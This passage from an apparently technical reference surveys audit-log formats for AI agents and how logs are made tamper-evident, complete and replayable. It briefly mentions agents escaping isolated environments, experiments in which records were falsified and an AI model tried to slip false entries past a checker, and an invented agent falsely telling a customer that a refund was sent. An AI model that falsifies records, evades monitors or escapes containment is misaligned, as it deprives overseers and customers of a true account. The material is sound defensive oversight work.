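In the lamp case, the auditor would have the payment company's record as well as the shop's, so some of the evidence would come from someone other than the shop. The method depends on every party passing on the identifier. If the shop dropped it, the payment company would still have a record of the payment, but the auditor would have to match that record to the customer's request by hand. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow each agent's operator to run its own record store, which they acknowledge requires more trust in the operator.

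Kühlewind works at Ericsson and Birkholz at the Fraunhofer institute for security research. Their September 2026 draft is also an individual submission. It describes how the parts of an audit system should fit together and includes example records, but it leaves the full record format for later work.

### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov, an independent researcher and again a sole author, published a more detailed schema, the Decision Event Schema, in April 2026. It is meant for systems that combine machine-learning models with written rules, such as those that score transactions for fraud.

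#### The survey of existing formats

Solozobov searched four academic databases for ways to record automated decisions and reports more than 25 formats, counting only those with a published, machine-readable definition of their fields. The paper describes only about a dozen formats and related specifications in any detail. They include an extension of a medical-records standard that stores a model's version and confidence, and a message header that traces data through a chain of military algorithms. Faramesh, a system that checks each agent action before it runs, has the format closest to an agent log. Its record contains the action, the policy version, and whether the system permitted, deferred or denied the action, but omits the agent's reasoning by design.

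Solozobov concludes that no existing format covers all four layers: the model's output, the evaluation of rules, the connections between systems that contribute to a decision, and governance information such as human overrides. This is broadly right, since monitoring tools, rule engines and model-tracking software keep separate logs that an auditor often has to join.

The claim that only the new schema covers all four layers is weaker, because Solozobov's choice of layers partly guarantees it. One layer is connections between systems, which the paper says no surveyed source treats as a separate requirement. On that reading, no earlier format can cover all four layers. The reading is debatable, since the military message header records which algorithm's output fed into which. The survey also cites OpenTelemetry's general specification from 2019 but does not discuss ATIF, Inspect or OpenTelemetry's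 conventions for generative AI.

#### The proposed fields

The schema has six groups of fields:

| Group | Contents | In the €140 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs with their sources and versions; configuration | The claim, the order, the shop's settings |
| Decision logic | Rules evaluated, model used, output, alternatives | "Above €100, ask a manager"; pay €140 |
| Decision boundary | Earlier decisions that fed into this one; systems that use the result | The payments agent |
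| Quality indicators | Confidence, completeness of the data, risk level | Whether a photo of the damage was missing |
| Human override | Whether a person intervened, who, why, and how long it took | The manager's consent |
| Time | Time, sequence number, hash chain, retention period | 10:04:10, decision 8812 |

Solozobov matches each group to a way in which evidence decays. The override group, for example, addresses interventions that become so routine that nobody reviews them. Solozobov admits that the schema's own fields could decay in the same way, such as when staff type the same reason into every override. Response times offer a partial check, because a manager who approves every refund within a second is probably not reading the claims.

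Only ten fields are mandatory in every record: the schema's version, the decision's ID and type, the kind of logic, the output, whether a person overrode it, the time, the sequence number, the hash chain, and the level of detail. The level of detail can be lightweight (about 200–500 bytes), sampled (2–5 kilobytes) or full (5–20 kilobytes), and operators are supposed to choose it based on the risk of the decision. Recording the level lets an auditor tell a deliberately short record from a damaged one. However, the ten fields do not identify the system that made the decision, the rule it applied or the information it had, so a lightweight record would be of little help in investigating a wrong refund.

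The schema is better at recording human involvement than Agent Audit Trail. In Sharif's format, a missing optional field can mean either that no person was involved or that nobody recorded it, whereas Solozobov requires an explicit yes or no every time. A "yes" also requires the person's role or pseudonym, the reason, the time, and the output before and after the intervention. The permitted kinds of override include "approval", so the manager's consent could be recorded if the shop counts consent to an unchanged refund as an override.

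The schema is weaker at recording outcomes. Its mandatory "output" is the decision itself, such as "pay €140". Once the software has sealed the record with a hash, later facts have to go into separate records that refer back to it. If the payment times out, the auditor learns of this only if somebody wrote one of these records.

#### The comparison with Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that checks requests against written rules. Before issuing a refund, the shop's harness could send OPA the amount and any approval, and OPA would return whether the rules allow the payment. OPA's decision log contains the input, the rule applied and its version, the result, an ID and the time. For the €140 refund, the log would show that the harness reported a manager's approval and that a particular version of the rule allowed the payment, but not whether the manager had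 actually approved it, whether the lamp was broken, or whether the payment went through.

Solozobov chose OPA's log for comparison because it is the only open-source format for policy decisions with an explicit schema and large-scale use in production. On a checklist of eleven capabilities, OPA's log has three and the new schema has all eleven. But Solozobov drew the list from the new schema's features, and one of the eleven is the link to the paper's categories of decay, which no other format could be expected to have. Operators can also include any data they choose in OPA's input, so they could add the model's version or the manager's role without a new schema.

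Nobody logged the same decisions in both formats. A more informative test would give auditors both sets of records and count how many questions they could answer from each. Solozobov estimated the paper's speed figures by dividing published speeds for other logging systems by assumed factors, from 2–5 for lightweight records to 10–50 for full ones. A benchmark of the schema itself was only planned.

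The schema does not cover most of the systems in this reference. Solozobov excludes continuous control, reinforcement-learning agents whose state keeps changing, and generative AI with open-ended output. These exclusions rule out the cooling controller and most of the refund agent's conversation. The refund itself might still fit, because it is a single decision with a definite result.

### AgentTrace

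AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, take a different approach. Their software, written at the University of California, Berkeley, attaches itself to an agent's program while it runs and produces three kinds of record:

- Operational records contain the calls inside the agent's own program, with summaries of their arguments and results, and their duration.
- Cognitive records contain prompts, replies and any reasoning trace, plan or reflection that the software can extract from them.
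- Contextual records contain the agent's dealings with the outside, such as web requests, database queries and files.

All three share an outer structure that includes an ID, the time, the kind of record, and the trace and span the record belongs to. In the lamp case, an auditor could follow the customer's complaint through the model's reasoning to the request that reached the payment service. OpenTelemetry does not record this much by default, and developers do not have to rewrite the agent to get it.

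For audit purposes, AgentTrace is more like an engineering trace than the other proposals are. Its published structure has no standard field for a user's authority, the rule applied or a person's approval. It writes operational and cognitive records to local files but sends contextual records mainly to a monitoring service, so an auditor who receives only the files could miss the payment request.

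AgentTrace lets the agent continue if the logging software fails. A company that monitors a service would want this, since a logging fault should not stop customers from getting help. An auditor would rather have the refund wait, because otherwise the agent can pay money with no record. Sharif's rule for high-risk systems leads to the auditor's preferred design, since it requires a record to exist before the payment.

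AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but report no measurements of it. They also report no test of whether the records help anyone find faults, detect attacks or assign responsibility.

#### The claim to be the first open standard

Structured formats for agent logs predate AgentTrace, although AlSayyad and colleagues conclude that it establishes the first open standard for structured agent logging. They cite AgentOps, a 2024 proposal that already organised an agent's reasoning, planning and tool use into a hierarchy of spans. AgentTrace also exports its records through OpenTelemetry, an existing open standard. If "agent" includes reinforcement-learning systems and robots, RLDS and the draft for the ethical black box are even earlier.

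"Standard" also overstates the status of a software package and a description by three researchers, with no standards body behind it and no named users. The paper's narrower claim, that earlier tools did not combine reasoning, program activity and outside contacts in one schema, is easier to defend.

A month later, Sharif wrote that no standard existed for how agents should log their activity, and the August version repeats this. Neither Sharif nor Solozobov cites AgentTrace. The three proposals for a common format appeared within about three months, apparently without building on each other.

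### What each proposal requires

| Information | Agent Audit Trail | Decision Event Schema | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent required; no standard field for the user | Not among the mandatory fields | Agent's name |
| Delegation | Required whenever an agent delegates | Optional links to earlier decisions | Only through linked spans |
| Rule applied | Optional | Required for rule-based decisions above the lightweight level | No standard field |
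| Human approval | Optional | Yes or no required; details if yes | No standard field |
| Outcome | Required | Decision required; later events in linked records | Completed or error, with a summary |

An auditor of the €140 refund would want the information in every row, but none of the three formats requires all of it. Their gaps differ, so an operator could combine the formats, but would then have to reconcile three sets of names and three definitions of what one record covers.

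### Adoption

There is little evidence that anyone uses these formats. Sharif thanks independent implementers who built production software from the March version but does not name them. Cowper (2026), in an article about that version, calls it "the closest thing to an emerging standard", but this is an opinion about the draft, not evidence of its use. Solozobov has published the Decision Event Schema as open-source code but names no organisation that uses it. There is also little public evidence that robot manufacturers have adopted the ethical black box as a shared format.

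Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents has its own audit record, with event types such as "tool_blocked" and "policy_violation" and four outcomes: success, failure, denied and error. If a refund times out, Agent Audit Trail has a separate outcome for the timeout, but Microsoft's record has to classify it as a failure or an error. Anyone comparing logs from the two would need a translation table and would lose some detail.

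Rival drafts have also appeared at the IETF. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) defines five audit types and a package of evidence for regulators. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the log's operator signs each record so that an agent cannot forge its own history. This gives less protection against a dishonest company that also operates the log.

In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed bringing this work together and requested an IETF meeting to form a working group on common audit records. Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle supported the request. The group would have linked a user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions and the resulting actions across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz have continued the work, revising their architecture draft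 in September, but there is no working group to adopt it.

None of the proposals has a published case of an outside auditor using its records. In the most detailed outside examination of agents so far, the investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face used OpenAI's ordinary transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board.

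## How records are shown to be unaltered and complete

Agent Audit Trail and the Decision Event Schema both link their records with a hash chain, which exposes later edits. An auditor also has to consider whether any records are missing, because somebody removed them or the software never wrote them, and whether any were false from the start.

| Problem | Example from the refund log | Safeguard |
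|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed a record | A €64 refund becomes €32 a week later | A hash chain, with its latest fingerprint in outside hands |
| A record is missing | The log omits a refund | Comparison with a list that the operator does not write |
| A record was false when written | The harness logs a failed payment as successful | Separate evidence of the event, such as a bank statement |

Financial auditors already separate occurrence from completeness, as Zhao points out. Under the auditing standard ISA 315, "occurrence" means that the events in the books happened, and "completeness" means that the books contain every event.

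Dai and colleagues tested how far a hash chain helps with these two problems. They added one to the record of aider, a harness for programming tasks, and made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A hash chain would also have preserved the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found in OpenAI's transcripts.

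### A hash chain with three records

The same content always has the same hash, or fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find other content that matches it. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current record and on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand. Suppose instead that each record is just a refund amount in euros and its fingerprint is the last three digits of 31 × h_(i−1) + amount, where h_(i−1) is the previous record's fingerprint. The chain starts from 0.

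| Record | Amount | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 31 × 0 + 32 = 32 | 032 |
| 2 | 64 | 31 × 32 + 64 = 1,056 | 056 |
| 3 | 15 | 31 × 56 + 15 = 1,751 | 751 |

Suppose someone changes the second amount from 64 to 32. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 024 for that record instead of the logged 056, which reveals the edit. If the editor also replaces 056 with 024, the third fingerprint no longer matches, because 31 × 24 + 15 is 759 and the log has 751. To hide the edit, the editor has to recalculate every fingerprint from the changed record to the end of the log.

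The operator can easily remove a record and recompute the fingerprints, because it has the whole file and the software that writes it. A log with the amounts 32, 32 and 15 and the fingerprints 032, 024 and 759 passes every check. The same log without the second refund, with the amounts 32 and 15 and the fingerprints 032 and 007, also passes. An auditor who receives either file cannot tell from it that another version existed.

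An operator can digitally sign records with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This stops outsiders from passing off forged records as the operator's, but an operator who rebuilds the chain can sign the new version too. Sharif recommends that an independent recorder sign with its own key, which helps if the operator has no access to that key.

Hash chains for timestamps go back to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey later designed a log to protect against an intruder who breaks into the computer that holds it. The computer replaces its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so the intruder never obtains the keys for entries made before the break-in and cannot secretly alter them. An operator who kept a copy of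 the first key could still recalculate all the others.

### What an outside witness adds

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of records in the log and the latest fingerprint. In the example, the witness would hold "3 records, 751". The edited log ends in 759 and the shortened log has only two records, so neither matches. If the log has since grown to five records, the auditor recalculates the chain through the third record and compares the resulting fingerprint with the one the witness stored.

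Protection begins at the deposit. If the agent issues a refund at 14:10 and the next deposit is at 15:00, the operator has 50 minutes to change the record without leaving a trace. The operator can also delay a deposit, so someone has to check for late ones. The witness never sees the records, which protects privacy but also means it cannot restore a record that the operator loses.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these safeguards by editing, deleting or swapping entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected every swap but missed the edit and the deletion at the last position, because no later entry held a fingerprint of the changed one. They report this as 90% detection, but the percentage depends on the positions they chose. In a log of that length, only about one in 10,000 randomly placed edits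 would go undetected.

They also created a second version of the log that began the same way as the original and was valid on its own, much like the operator's rebuilt chain. The hash chain exposed none of the ten versions made this way, but outside deposits exposed them all.

Who the witness is matters more than the technique. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a hash-chained file. Anyone can check the file without permission from the company that runs the agent. That company could still delete the records of a bad day and rebuild the chain, and a witness it controlled would prove nothing to a customer. The package's author, Brian Kuan, has an interest in this argument because he plans to fund the work by selling a witness service. The argument still holds, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*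 (2026) likewise concludes that people must still trust an operator that runs its own append-only log. Kuan told Zorz that most of the package's users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

A customer, an auditor or a commercial timestamping service could act as witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. With a blockchain, two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Few shops need this. The refund agent's operator, for example, already has a contract with the payment company and could name a witness in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a cheaper service may be the better choice in such cases.

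### Merkle trees and short proofs

A chain is awkward for checking a single record. To connect one refund to a deposited fingerprint, an auditor has to recalculate the chain through every later record up to the deposit. In a log with a million refunds, this could expose the data of hundreds of thousands of customers unrelated to the case.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software computes a fingerprint for each record, then a fingerprint for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one, the root, is left. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

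```
                    root
              /              \
          h1-4                h5-8
         /    \              /    \
      h1-2    h3-4        h5-6    h7-8
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose a witness holds the root and the auditor wants to know whether record 6 belongs to the log. The operator supplies the record and the fingerprints h5, h7-8 and h1-4. The auditor computes h6 from the record, combines it with h5 to get h5-6, combines that with h7-8 to get h5-8, and combines that with h1-4 to get a root. If it matches the witness's copy, the record was in the log when the operator deposited the root. The auditor never sees the contents of the other seven records.

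This set of fingerprints is called an inclusion proof. It has one fingerprint for each level of the tree, so a log of n records needs about log₂ n. A million records need 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, that proof is 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds one more fingerprint. Researchers had made such structures practical well before anyone logged AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

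The best-known use is Certificate Transparency. A website's certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. If a certification authority issues one to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe public certificate logs that anyone can search for suspicious entries. Each log is a Merkle tree, so its users can obtain a short proof that today's version contains everything in yesterday's. The 2021 draft of that specification explains how outsiders can catch a faulty log. The log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and the timestamp is evidence of a fault if the log later cannot prove that the certificate is included.

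Certificate Transparency also has a way to make its logs complete, which agent logs lack. Browsers are meant to refuse any certificate that is not in a log, so an authority gains nothing by leaving one out. An equivalent for the refund agent would be a payment company that pays a refund only with proof that the shop has logged the request. Without such a rule, an auditor can use an inclusion proof to confirm that a particular refund is in the log, but not that every refund is.

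### SCITT, a standard for transparent registries

The IETF has generalised this design as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June, sets out the standard. Unlike the individual drafts for agent logs, it has IETF approval, as a Proposed Standard.

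Registration takes four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a software company, signs a statement.
2. It sends the statement to a registry, which the standard calls a transparency service.
3. The registry checks the signature and its own published rules for admission, then adds the statement to an append-only log.
4. The registry returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

Anyone who trusts the registry's public key can check the receipt without contacting the registry. A companion standard, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), defines the receipt's format. The IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), which describes the interface software would use to register statements and fetch receipts, was still a draft in May.

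The registry must also show everyone the same history. Otherwise it could give a regulator one version of the log and a customer another, each with valid proofs. An issuer can register the same statement with several registries to avoid relying on one. If the content is sensitive, the issuer can register only a fingerprint of it.

Birkholz and colleagues wrote the standard for software supply chains, where a statement might list a program's components or report a security test. The standard has no fields for agents, but the shop could use the registry as a witness by registering the root of its refund log every hour and keeping the receipts.

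SCITT makes issuers accountable for what they sign, but it does not make them honest, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge. They list a complete history of statements about a product among the benefits, although the registry holds only what issuers send it. If the refund log omits a payment, the registry will still issue a valid receipt for the incomplete log.

### Where the recorder sits

The value of a second account of the same events depends on where the recorder sits and who controls it.

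| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | The program's internal steps, prompts and replies | Anything after a crash; the work of other programs | The operator, and possibly the agent |
| Harness | The model's input, tool calls, results, blocked requests | What a tool did beyond its reply | The operator |
| Gateway for tool traffic | Every request and reply that passes through | The reasons for a request; traffic by other routes | Whoever runs the gateway |
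| Model provider | The prompt and reply of each model call | Whether a tool carried out the request | The model provider |
| Tool provider | The requests it received and what it did | Requests that never arrived; the customer's complaint | The tool provider |

The same idea works for controllers. The building's management software records which settings reached the cooling equipment, and the electricity company's meter provides an outside check on the energy figures used to calculate the reward.

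Dai and colleagues systematically tested the use of a second record, kept outside the harness, of all traffic with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared the two records for possible omissions, which appeared only in the second record, and possible inventions, which appeared only in the harness's record.

In the strictest test, the team fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but, using only the exceptions the team had named in advance, also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's last tool result never goes back to the model. The team wrote further exceptions for this case after seeing the records.

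They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to insert false entries that the software would miss. The software caught all 65 attempts with new wording but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record, because it checked only whether the sentence had appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, in which each ledger entry can support only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from another harness, neither of which the original version had flagged.

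Recording at one point is not always enough. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failed software test results to passes before they reached either the model or the record. The half of the ledger that recorded model traffic therefore contained the false results. The other half recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

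These results depend on an honest operator, since the operator ran both the ledger and the harness. To check the ledger, the team retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. Provider records are therefore a promising way to verify what the model received and wrote, though the team checked only one provider. All the runs lasted seven minutes or less, so the method has not yet been tested on an agent that works for days.

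A gateway or ledger is useful only if the agent cannot bypass it. In the strictest test, the network blocked every other route, and no outside connection succeeded. Operators do not always manage to contain agents, some of which escaped their isolated environments in July. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a gateway on hardware that certifies which program is running, so that an outsider can compare that program with a published version.

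### Reconciling 40 logged refunds with 42 receipts

An auditor should match refunds in the agent's log to the payment company's receipts by order number and amount, because comparing totals can understate how many log entries are missing. In an invented example, the log for 4 June shows 40 refund calls and the receipts show 42. The totals differ by two, but three receipts have no log entry and one log entry has no receipt. The other 39 entries match.

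| Unmatched item | Likely explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry for €20, no receipt | The request never reached the payment company | The harness's error entry; the customer's account |
| Second receipt for the same €32 lamp | The harness retried after a timeout and logged only the first attempt | A separate number for each attempt |
| Receipt for €45 at 23:20 UTC | It was already 5 June on the shop's clock | The next day's log |
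| Receipt for €120 | Unclear | The payment company's record of who sent the request |

The counts therefore differ by only two, although there are four discrepancies. One is due only to time zones, but another means that a customer received €32 twice. Equal counts would not have shown that the lists matched. Without the duplicate payment and the late refund, both lists would have had 40 entries, because the missing €20 entry and the unexplained €120 entry would have offset each other in the count.

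The €120 refund is the serious one because it needed a manager's consent. Zhao describes a similar case, in which a signed and hash-chained log contains three emails but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that nobody logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao leaves the case undecided and names the record that would resolve it. For the refund, that record would need to distinguish the agent's requests from those of employees. The payment company cannot supply it if the agent and employees share a credential.

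Refuting the claim that all of the agent's June refunds followed the rules takes less evidence than supporting it. To refute it, the auditor needs only one refund that demonstrably came from the agent and a complete approval log with no consent for that refund. To support it, the auditor has to match every receipt for the month and check each refund against the rules. Even then, the conclusion assumes that the agent had no other way to pay customers and that the payment company's list is accurate. The company is independent of the shop, but it has an interest in the result if its own software caused a double payment.

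If the approval log has a gap at the time of the refund, it can't show whether the refund was approved. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure, not as evidence that the agent broke the rules.

### OpenAI's missing audit events

Logs can lose records by accident. In November 2025, OpenAI divided a large service into smaller ones, and one of these lacked a setting it needed to publish audit events, so its events disappeared. According to OpenAI's incident report (2026), an unrelated fault had disrupted the alarm for publishing errors, and no alarm existed for a drop in the number of events. OpenAI learned of the problem about three months later, on 19 February 2026, when customers reported it. Engineers fixed it within two and a half hours.

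The missing events were of 18 types and concerned the administration of customers' accounts, such as creating an access key or adding a user, rather than steps taken by agents. An investigator would need these events to find out who created the key that an agent used. OpenAI could reconstruct only part of them from other data. The field that identified who had acted, including the user and the internet address, was permanently lost, and for six types of event only the latest change to each item survived.

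A hash chain over the published log would have passed every check during those three months, because the missing events never reached it. Sequence numbers might not have revealed the loss either, because a stream of events that stops altogether leaves no gap in the numbering. Each source would have to report regularly how many events it had produced, even if there were none, so that a missing report would raise an alarm.

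OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in the number of events of each type, and it is adding a second place to store the record of who took each action. It also suggested that customers consult their own identity and change records for the affected period. Customers that had kept these could reconstruct some of what OpenAI had lost.

### What the protection costs

Making a log tamper-evident adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 20.3 microseconds to write a plain log entry and 47.6 microseconds with their full system. The extra 27 microseconds are negligible compared with a payment request that takes a second. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds because the software prepares and signs a deposit after every 100 events. It could do this in the background instead.

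Storage grew from 272 to 512 bytes per event, but 204 of the extra 240 bytes came from the more detailed record format rather than the protection. These figures come from artificial workloads on one computer. On 38 events from real SWE-agent runs, the extra time was about 14 microseconds.

The price of blockchain deposits varies far more. For 100,000 events with a deposit after every 100, the team estimated $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Both estimates rest on assumed fees, which fluctuate. Depositing after every 1,000 events cuts the Ethereum cost to $689, but at one event per second it gives the operator almost 17 minutes to alter a record unnoticed.

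Keeping an independent second record takes more resources. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form they stored it. Someone outside the operator would also have to run such a ledger and keep another copy of the customers' messages. For refunds, much of this extra storage and work is unnecessary because the payment company already keeps receipts for its own accounts.

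## What a record can show about why an action was chosen

A complete and unaltered log can show that the agent refunded €64 for one broken €32 lamp, but an auditor will usually also want to know why. That can mean several questions, which this table lists from the one that needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most.

| Question | What the auditor needs | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
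| What happened? | The input, the action requested and carried out, the result, the times and the versions | The agent read a claim for one lamp and paid for two |
| Would the same input lead to the same action again? | All of that, plus the exact input in the form the model or policy received it, a working copy of the system, its settings and random state, and the recorded tool results | Whether the overpayment was a rare slip or happens every time |
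| What would the system have done with a different input? | All of that, plus a way to change one part of the input and run the system again, usually many times | Whether a clearer company rule would have prevented the overpayment |

Reading the log is enough to find out what happened. Answering the other two questions requires an experiment, and the log must contain everything needed to set it up.

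### Re-running a controller's policy

Controllers are easier to audit than AI agents because an operator can store the whole policy. Given the same weights, input normalisation, random state and observation, the software should choose the same action, apart from small rounding differences on other hardware.

Normalisation is easy to forget. Networks learn better when all their inputs have similar sizes, so the software usually converts each reading x to z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the average of past readings and σ is their typical spread. Some training programs keep updating μ and σ and store them separately from the weights. Suppose a policy sets the fan to 58 + 20z per cent, where z is the normalised outdoor temperature. On the day in question, μ was 20 °C and σ was 10 °C, so a reading of 31 °C gives z = 1.1 and a fan speed of 80%. An auditor who loads a later file with μ = 25 °C and σ =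 8 °C gets z = 0.75 and a fan speed of 73%, and may wrongly conclude that the log is false.

If the policy chooses at random, the auditor also needs the state of the random number generator at that step. A seed determines the whole sequence of random numbers, but the auditor would still have to work out how many the software had already used. Counting them would be tedious for the cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, which sampled a large number of candidate actions at every step. If the policy has a memory, the auditor also needs the contents of that memory from the previous step.

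An exact match confirms that the stored policy produces the logged action, but it doesn't explain why. The network computes a fan speed from the readings by multiplication and addition, and none of the intermediate numbers has a label such as "water too warm". The auditor can change an input to see whether the action changes. At an outdoor temperature of 25 °C, the invented policy would set the fan to 68% instead of the logged speed, so the outdoor temperature affected the action. But real readings change together. A cooler day also brings cooler tower water, so changing one reading alone can create conditions that never occur in the plant and were absent from the policy's training.

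If the log includes the controller's forecasts, the auditor can see which limit ruled out a setting, but not why the network made those forecasts.

### Replaying an agent's run

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one model call within an agent's run as

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Here S is the agent's current state, including the conversation, retrieved documents and available tools. P is the model's probability distribution over the next token, D is the procedure that picks tokens from it, and R is the state of the random number generator. If all of these and the numerical details of the computation stay fixed, the output Y is the same every time. The harness then turns Y into an action, whose result depends on the outside world. Even with the same seed, the result can differ because a database entry has changed or a request has timed out.

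Their tutorial lists where variation can enter and how to control it:

| Source of variation | What a replay needs |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The settings and the generator's state |
| The computation itself | The same model version, hardware, numerical routines and grouping of requests, most of which a customer of a hosted model cannot control |
| Assembly of the model's input | The exact input, including retrieved documents, memories, tools and rules |
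| The harness's handling of the output | The same parser, validation rules and timing |
| Tools and the outside world | Recorded tool results or a snapshot of the environment |

Recorded tool results also make a replay safe. In the invented refund run, the payment service timed out and the agent told the customer that the €32 was on its way. To replay it, the auditor gives the agent the same complaint and answers its database query with the stored reply and its refund request with the stored timeout. No money moves, and the auditor can see whether the agent makes the same unfounded claim.

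Replaying an agent from its log works only while the agent repeats its original actions. If the replayed agent decides to check the payment's status and the original agent never did, the log contains no response to that check. The auditor then has to stop or invent a plausible response, and anything after an invented response is a simulation of what might have happened.

### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

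Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of tokens. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, the same input often produces different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

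The differences begin with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Thinking Machines Lab found that a model can respond differently to the same request because the server processes it together with other customers' requests. The size of the group affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so a shop's refund agent can get a slightly different calculation when other companies are busy. Where two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference is enough to swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards can differ. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the computation gives identical results when the server handles an identical set of requests.

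All 1,000 answers were identical when the routines added in the same order whatever the group's size, but these routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a widely used serving program adopted the method, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a later overhead of about 34%. That figure may be incomplete, because *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) says the published speed tests ran with the server's cache turned off. The cache reuses work on text that the server has already processed, which can itself change the order of additions, even when requests arrive one at a time.

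*LLM-42* (2026) also found that deterministic operation was substantially slower, which may explain why companies use it mostly for debugging and verification. An auditor who turns it on afterwards will get a repeatable answer, but not necessarily the one the customer received. To make the original decision reproducible, the operator has to use deterministic mode when the agent first acts.

Different text in a replay is not evidence that somebody altered the log, so auditors should compare actions instead of wording. For example, "New York City" is nearly the same answer as "Queens, New York", but a refund of €64 instead of €32 is a different action.

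### Running the same decision many times

One replay may differ by chance, so an auditor learns more from a hundred. Suppose the refund agent is given the logged input 100 times and pays €64 instead of €32 in 30 of them. The true rate of overpayment is probably between about 21% and 39%, and the shop has a systematic problem. If none of the 100 runs overpays, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would add up to a lot of money for a shop with thousands of refunds.

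The auditor can then change the company's instruction from "refund damaged goods" to "refund only the damaged items" and run the agent another 100 times. If overpayments fall from 30 to 2, the vague wording contributed to overpayments in general. The wording is then also a likely cause of the €64 refund on 4 June, but the test can't prove this, because the agent sometimes overpays with the better instruction too.

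Researchers apply the same idea to sentences in a reasoning trace. In the method described in *Thought Anchors* (2025), the model continues its trace 100 times with a particular sentence and 100 times without it, and the final answers are compared. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt usually affected the answers more than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. For the refund agent, the sentence to test would be "The total is €64, below the limit".

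Removing a sentence does not always remove the idea, because the model may write it again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore adds a stricter measure that uses only continuations where the idea never returns. A low score on this measure can still mislead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that a strong model evaluating a logical expression may reach the right answer from any point in its trace, so no single step appears necessary.

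All of this requires the model that made the decision. If the provider has withdrawn that model, or changed it without changing its name, any test the auditor runs will be on a different system.

### TRACE: changing one component at a time

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments), a framework for such experiments and a different project from AgentTrace. It runs agents in Pi, an open-source harness, and lets a researcher change the model, instructions, tools or stored memories while everything else stays the same. Search tools can return fixed results so that changes to the web don't affect the runs.

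Like Inspect, TRACE records the model's complete input before each call. It also logs the request as the harness sent it, every tool definition and call, how each memory entered the input, and any changes to files. Like OpenTelemetry, TRACE has fields for the requested and reported model names. It fills in both for every run, although the reported name is only what the provider claims.

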